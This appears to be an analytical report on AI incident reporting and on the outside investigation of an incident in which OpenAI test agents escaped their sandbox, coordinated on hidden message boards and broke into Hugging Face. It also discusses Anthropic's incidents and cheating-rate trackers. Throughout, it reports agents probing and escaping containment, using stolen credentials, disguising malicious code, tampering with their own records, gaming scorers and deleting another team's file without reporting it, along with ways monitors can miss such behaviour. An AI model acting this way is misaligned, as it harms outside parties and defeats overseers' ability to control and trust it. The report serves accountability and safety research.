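|---|---|---|
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3% |
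| Significant: real cost to recover | 739 | 20% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 2,112 | 59% |
| All, including negligible and unrated | 3,607 | 100% |

The same database could support a headline figure of 121 incidents or 3,607. Publishing the number at each level is most informative.

Severity ratings also depend on what the scale measures. Reward Hacking in the Wild grades the damage, while METR grades how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. OpenAI's use of a dormant German wiki as a message board did little damage, but outside researchers found about 18,000 posts there, some of which helped agents get around sandbox restrictions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A scale based only on damage would rate this incident as trivial and miss the coordination between agents, so databases should record damage and behaviour separately.

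### Rates with a stated denominator

In December the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which avoids some of these problems. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

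Every model faces the same scenarios, so the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is meaningful, but smaller differences often aren't. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario would score 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

People can misreport a rate even when its denominator is clearly stated. Faisal wrote that Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", but the figure is a share of runs. There were only 25 scenarios, so cheating in one of them would be 4%. The 0.8% rate also applies only to Gray Swan's tasks, which may give agents more or fewer chances to cheat than a customer's work does.

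*最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the raw counts from AISI's July cyber tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). GPT-6.2 Sol, a later model, scored 1.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI's models may well have improved, but we can't tell from these figures by how much, because AISI counted attempts to cheat on hacking tasks and Gray Swan counted cheating on ordinary tasks.

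Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers. It also keeps its test material secret, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Near misses and shared databases

The January incident is the strongest argument for reporting near misses. The model got online by the same route that Anthropic's research model used in a later incident. If someone had noticed in January, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the route months earlier. Even if the model had found the open connection and left it alone, the warning would have been just as useful, though the run would have harmed nobody and fallen below most reporting thresholds.

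After researchers published their findings about the German wiki, OpenAI said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. It promised a framework within weeks. Anthropic said in its September report that it was setting up a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what to report and when.

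Judging by the Axios figure, requiring developers to describe every near miss individually would make the important ones hard to find. Developers could write individual reports whenever a model gets past a technical barrier or finds one missing, even if it does no harm. For failed attempts, a count and the number of runs would usually be enough. Anthropic did something close to this when it published how often Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in training.

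Developers also have to notice an incident before they can report it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that developers first need a way to detect communication between agents, since outsiders pieced together what was happening on the wiki.

A shared database would let developers learn from each other's near misses before they had incidents of their own. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already had a playbook for companies to exchange details of threats to AI systems, described in Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). But the playbook concerns attacks on AI models, whereas in the July incidents AI models carried out the attacks.

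Companies might share more if they could do so anonymously, as two did with METR. But two anonymous entries may describe the same event, and nobody can ask the company a follow-up question. A trusted organisation could avoid these problems by keeping the names private and giving each event one public number, which every later report and correction would use. Each entry should list how many runs were involved, how many were searched, whether the testers had asked for the behaviour, and which safeguards were on. The four Opus 4.7 runs would then appear as one incident with four runs, so researchers could count either incidents or runs.

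## Investigation by outsiders

Until late July 2026, the public knew about the agents' behaviour only from the companies involved and unnamed sources. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the records. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who a few days earlier had posted the list of 13 points to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, the last on 16 August.

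METR does not take payment from companies for independent assessments, and OpenAI paid it nothing. OpenAI did give the team about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

According to the team's report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%.

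### What the team could examine

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published its own proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

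METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower investigations could get basic facts out sooner. The August investigation was of this narrower kind.

| What METR proposed | What the team got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
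| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |

The most serious gap was the investigators' lack of access to the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. But it prevented the investigators from changing one condition at a time, such as replacing an impossible task with a solvable one, to see whether the agents still attacked. OpenAI could perhaps have let them run the model under supervision on machines with no outside connection.

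OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. Six resemble questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. That question is fair, given how many of the test's tasks seem to be impossible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because other people built the test and the agreement had no matching question about OpenAI's safeguards or training.

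The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned fixes. The team could not look into whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that an agent first gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts support the end date, but the agreement did not cover checking the start date. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The team saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the team was not missing any critical steps. Outsiders therefore learned almost nothing first-hand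 about the message boards in May and June, and nothing about the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July.

OpenAI's own report drew partly on the team's findings, and the team did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Readers could easily mistake the two reports for confirmation of each other because they were published on the same day.

### How the findings changed with the data

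OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice, and the team's understanding changed a lot each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Main types of message identified, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
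| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Large joint projects reconstructed, tampering with records discovered |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, so together they make up only about 70,000 messages and files. The team received the full set near the end of the last day of its first visit, too late to do much with it. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like that finds agents that attacked Hugging Face but can miss agents that mostly worked on other projects.

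On 3 August the team asked for broader data to check whether it had seen all the relevant activity. It also offered to continue with the existing data and describe the limits in its report. OpenAI preferred this, saying it would need much more time to assemble complete records. On 7 August the team submitted a draft, in which it warned that its transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI ran its own check, reached the same conclusion, and invited the team back to work with a larger set.

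OpenAI built the new set with a simple rule that the team could describe and verify. The set included every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that had interacted with the main message board, 1,196 transcripts in total. Some were already in the earlier set.

With these, the team could usually tell which agents had written a message and which had read it. "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, turned out to be the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The team had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

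The team also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some entries misstated what had happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. Better tampering would be harder to spot, so METR can't rule out that it missed some. If the team had published its draft of 7 August, readers would not have known about any of this.

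The larger set was probably only one reason for the discovery. If the rate was similar in the earlier set, about 20 of those 285 transcripts would also have contained altered entries. The team had missed the tampering in its first search for deception. It found the cases through follow-up work and then ran a new search specifically for tampering.

### Checking whether the records were complete

To find out how much was missing from its transcripts, the team took a random sample of messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. With complete transcripts, it should have found nearly all of these agents.

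In August the team sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and traced three of those to their authors. OpenAI then searched more closely for the same 15 authors. It also ran the check on a larger sample, drawing 2,000 messages at random and keeping about 300 that were very clearly about the attack.

| Check | Transcripts | Messages | Authors found | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
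| METR's first search | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 7–45% |
| OpenAI's closer search | About 285 | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 20–64% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 285 | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| METR's final search | About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) | 95–100% |

The ranges, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, account only for random sampling error. Searches can also miss authors who are in the set. When the team and OpenAI searched for the same 15 authors, the team found three and OpenAI found six, so the team had missed at least half of those present. A failed search looks the same as a missing transcript, so it makes the data seem less complete than it is. OpenAI's larger sample has this problem too, and the company estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

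The initial result of three out of 15 seemed to prove that most of the activity was missing, since even the top of the range was below 50%. The closer search raised the top of the range to 64%, so that conclusion was no longer safe. OpenAI's larger sample settled the question.

In the final check, the team found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 of the 100 cases. In six others, it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing some activity. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that it has records of only a bit over 90%.

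This is strong evidence that the team had nearly all the agents that posted on the main board. It is much weaker evidence about agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board, because the sample came from the board. Agents also passed some files to each other through outside services. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained access that probably let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they made important changes, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

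### Relying on one of the models involved

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and they made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

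The results also depended on how the team phrased its instructions. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring, gave about 50%.

Bias is harder to catch than a wrong number. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team then had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

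METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident it would have detected a lie. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human team could have done the work in the time available.

That is a good reason to use AI for the analysis, but not to depend on a model that was involved in the incident. Hugging Face's staff had already used an open-weight model to analyse their records of the attack. An investigator could run such a model on the developer's own computers, so that no confidential transcripts left the company. If its analysis of an episode differed from Sol's, people would know to read that transcript themselves.

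### Whether the investigation was independent

Many readers were glad to have the report, but critics thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Some argued that the investigation wasn't independent, since OpenAI had set its limits, could redact the report, and could decide not to invite anyone next time. One suggestion was to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after a plane crash, and to require this by law for incidents above a certain severity.

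METR partly concedes the point, admitting that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some of its judgment calls. But it emphasises how much OpenAI helped. OpenAI brought in METR's team while its own investigation was still running, answered questions and twice supplied more data. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

The answers METR reports from OpenAI were mostly practical. OpenAI cited the time needed to assemble full records, and told the team that it could not feasibly reconstruct the exact time of each action with the time and computing power available. The team had to estimate those times, and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

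The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control over the questions, but there is less reason to distrust the answers. The finding that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined a coordinated attack reflects badly on the company, and METR's own list of limitations includes most of the critics' objections.

If the law required developers to admit investigators, investigators would feel much less pressure to stay on good terms with developers, because a developer could not respond to an unwelcome report by refusing access next time. This would work best if a public body chose the investigators and paid for their work. Otherwise they would still need hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing from the company they were investigating.

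### Later agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies gave outsiders more access in the autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and listed incident reporting among their tasks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under these terms. The company was also in early talks with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

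The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

METR had previously worked on stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but the reviewers had to base their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

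METR had more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

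METR published a related assessment the same day, on how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They had far more time than the team at OpenAI. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

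Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Anthropic can't veto a report once METR has written it, but it can still decide whether to let METR stay.

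OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
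| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR's access to this stage addresses a gap in the August investigation, in which investigators could not examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

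Apollo Research's terms are also clearer than the August terms in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises to set out the conditions under which its staff work.

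Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to provide employee-level access. The agreements fall short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

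Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does this kind of work. But the argument is right about the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it and so would not have given it to outsiders for pre-launch testing.

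Outsiders who already work at a company could also start investigating an incident sooner. The August team spent much of its second visit finding out how OpenAI had put its data together, which people already on site might have known. But the OpenAI agreements cover specific subjects, such as the one training run in METR's assessment, so an incident elsewhere could require new negotiations while records are being lost. Developers could avoid this by agreeing in advance which incidents will trigger an outside investigation, who will lead it, and which records staff must preserve from the first day.

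### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Investigators who can't search a company's systems need its employees to tell them what records exist and what they mean. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and one of them says the reason was contact with METR.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), The Wall Street Journal was first to report, on 1 October, that three OpenAI safety researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not disclose what the information was or who had received it.

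The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job, and received no further details. The letter describes Balesni as working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models, and carefully removing sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

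OpenAI disputed this on 9 October. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work requires a high degree of trust.

The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to METR can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Korbak's statement also doesn't establish that the dispute was about the Hugging Face investigation, since METR and OpenAI have worked together on other projects.

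The dismissals could make future investigations harder, whichever account is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may decide not to mention relevant records, and investigators would not know to ask for them.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against mistakes and careless remarks, but it also gives the company a say over which employees' accounts become public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

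The rule covers what Apollo may publish, but employees also need to know what they may tell investigators. Before an investigation starts, a developer could give them a written list of what they may share and name someone who can quickly answer questions about anything not on it. If a dispute still led to a dismissal, someone outside the company's management could review the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion.

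## Testing claims about what caused an incident

OpenAI, its outside investigators and commentators have proposed at least six causes for the Hugging Face intrusion. All six could be true at once, because they are answers to different questions.

| Proposed cause | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | Why were these models willing to break in? |
| Some tasks were impossible | Why did some agents look beyond their task when others didn't? |
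| Models had learned to cooperate | Why did hundreds of agents join? |
| Safeguards and monitoring were absent | Why did nothing stop them? |
| The boundary was flawed | How could they reach another company? |
| Staff missed the warnings | Why were the tests still running in July? |

A contributing cause is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Most incidents have several, and people tend to name the one that distinguishes the incident from whatever they are comparing it with. For example, the agents that joined the attack used the same package server as those that didn't, so the server can't explain why only some joined. But it explains nearly all of the difference between the attack and a test on machines with no outside connection.

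The choice also affects who looks responsible. Other people built ExploitGym and its impossible tasks, while OpenAI controlled the training, the safeguards and the boundary.

OpenAI's August report blamed the models' behaviour on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. It is hard to accept that this combination was rare, because any large run of the test was likely to produce it. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit as intended, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

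### Impossible tasks

The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. According to METR, the agent that started the main board in July had concluded that its task was impossible, and in its first message it asked other agents for ideas. In a similar case during training on 8 May, an agent needed online files that it had no permitted way to reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to get internet access through the package server.

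Part of the association could be because agents with hard tasks work longer and so have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The 198 tasks probably include some that are possible but very hard, so the 93% figure can't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of extra time.

The figure also doesn't show that an impossible task was enough to make an agent join. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so at least 73% of those 4,400 never used it, though some may have stopped before they could find it.

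An impossible task may be more dangerous when the agent has no way to give up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the test environment shut down a research model's target machine after 24 hours, and the model then attacked outsiders. Anthropic later replayed the transcript with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding the target gone. When Anthropic started the replay from a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

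### Cheating and cooperation learned in training

OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library by studying how the original responded to inputs. Instead, it broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system rewarded the answer. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed their infrastructure increasingly often.

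One would expect this if rewards had reinforced the behaviour. But models also become more capable during training, which could lead them to attempt more break-ins. The reviewers knew what had happened in July and what to look for. OpenAI also had no version of the model trained without the rewarded cheating to compare it with.

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind on its own models. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits, a task that a model could not complete honestly, and a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its eight regular models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, did so in 38% of runs.

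The regular Opus 4.8 faced the same impossible task, message board and weak boundary, so the different result probably comes from the training. This is the best evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such an attack, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's model had been rewarded for cheating enough to have this effect. The same model can also behave very differently in different simulations. Claude Mythos 5 never attacked in this one, but took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

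The evidence on cooperation is less direct. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and believes the models generalised from this to improvised channels. In training, some agents left notes in shared storage, often as a memory aid, and other agents that found the notes inferred that they were not alone. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

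OpenAI's rebuild of the package server on 6 July was an accidental test because it erased the old messages. Agents still created a new board within a day of the tests restarting, so leftover messages can't explain the July board. This makes a learned tendency more likely.

Agents did not need to cooperate to escape, since they were back online about 16 hours before the new board appeared. Cooperation does help explain the scale of the attack. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. In each of Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, agents worked alone, so a model can break into an outside organisation without help.

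### OpenAI's experiment with production settings

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and harness from its products, compared with the shorter, more generic prompts it uses for testing research models. The products' system prompt contains standing instructions for agents, including to stay within bounds.

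These experiments are better evidence than an association because OpenAI changed the conditions itself and measured the result. But it changed the prompt and the harness together, so either could have caused the result. The report describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as belonging to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in another. It calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If the original rate was 10%, a 100-fold drop would bring it to 0.1%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 runs without an attack.

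OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. It may have used GPT-5.6 Sol because it had already locked the research model away. If so, it tested a model that ran only about 5% of the agents involved.

The effect might also be weaker in long runs. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Some of OpenAI's agents worked for days, so an instruction at the start might have had little influence by the end.

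Even so, the result suggests that OpenAI took more risk than the test required. It had to switch off the filters to measure hacking ability, but it could have told agents to leave outside systems alone. If the 100-fold drop had applied evenly, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. The number could also have been zero, because a smaller group might never have found a way in. Or it could have been much higher than seven, because one agent's discovery could have led the rest to join.

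### Would monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timing is plausible because the agents had been online for more than three days when they first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They often stated explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing.

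But OpenAI does not explain how it tested this. The investigation had also helped OpenAI get better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The monitor benefited from that knowledge, which nobody had in early July, so this incident was much easier for it to catch than the next one would be.

A fair test would freeze the monitor, run it on all of that week's records in their original order, and count both correct and false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would raise 20 false alarms in a test with 20,000 agents. OpenAI should also try the monitor on incidents that weren't used to design it, since one of Anthropic's monitors mostly missed the Mythos 5 incident after reading the model's claims that everything was simulated.

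Someone also has to act on an alert, but OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this change could matter as much as the new monitor.

### The boundary and the missed warnings

The boundary is the strongest candidate for a necessary cause, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face without some route to the internet, regardless of how they were trained.

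iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in containers (a common way of isolating programs), puts the emphasis here. It argues that "containers don't contain", because of flaws in the operating system kernel underneath them, and that agents are already good at combining several weaknesses.

The events of 9 July partly support this. Two agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, but when one of them tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got through only by exploiting the package server. Stronger containers alone would not have been enough, since other agents had used the server to get online the day before.

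OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the same server in late June, and it still let cyber tests resume on 7 July with the rebuilt server connected to the outside. It could not have known about the zero-day, but replacing the server with a fixed collection of software that had no outside connection would have closed this route anyway.

Judging the missed warnings is harder because hindsight makes the important alerts stand out. Deciding whether the responders on 27 June made an unreasonable mistake would require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled and how many had proved harmless. By 5 July the case for stopping was much stronger because responders had found that agents controlled the server. They fixed the server but left the agents' behaviour unexplained. A missed warning can be a contributing cause even if everyone who saw it responded sensibly with the information they had.

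### What the agents wanted

On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had been looking for solutions to the test. The next day, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described a plot "intended to steal the answers". In August, METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents had already worked out the flags, so they had little use for the answers. But they wrongly believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured through the assigned flaw. Some hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer made its decisions.

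METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The agents could assign several motives to one attacker.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
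| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 attackers and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If 15 of the attackers labelled as seeking the scorer were actually seeking solutions or records, the two counts would be roughly equal.

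The sample also covers only agents that joined at the peak. The search for Hugging Face credentials had begun two days earlier, when the agent that founded the board wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. Many later agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

METR's account is still more convincing than OpenAI's because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. But OpenAI's August report repeated that the agents were trying to find solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that wants to fool the scorer. Wanting to fool the scorer is also more worrying, since it led agents to practise falsifying the records that people use to check them.

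According to both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account found a wider plan to harm Hugging Face. That doesn't make the behaviour innocent, because METR found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

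In July, Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and acknowledged it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of their beliefs.

Anthropic had since tested those accounts. For the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, it showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, about 1% of the total.

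Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

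If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour much more. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity, but found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted what it wrote.

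The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had identified the company it was attacking as real. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model continued, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless page reading, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it never checked.

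Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on. Anthropic did find that it had probably made the problem worse by leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. These exercises reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task, and Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises had a median biased-reasoning score of 2 out of 10, compared with 4 for Mythos 5 (lower is better). Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

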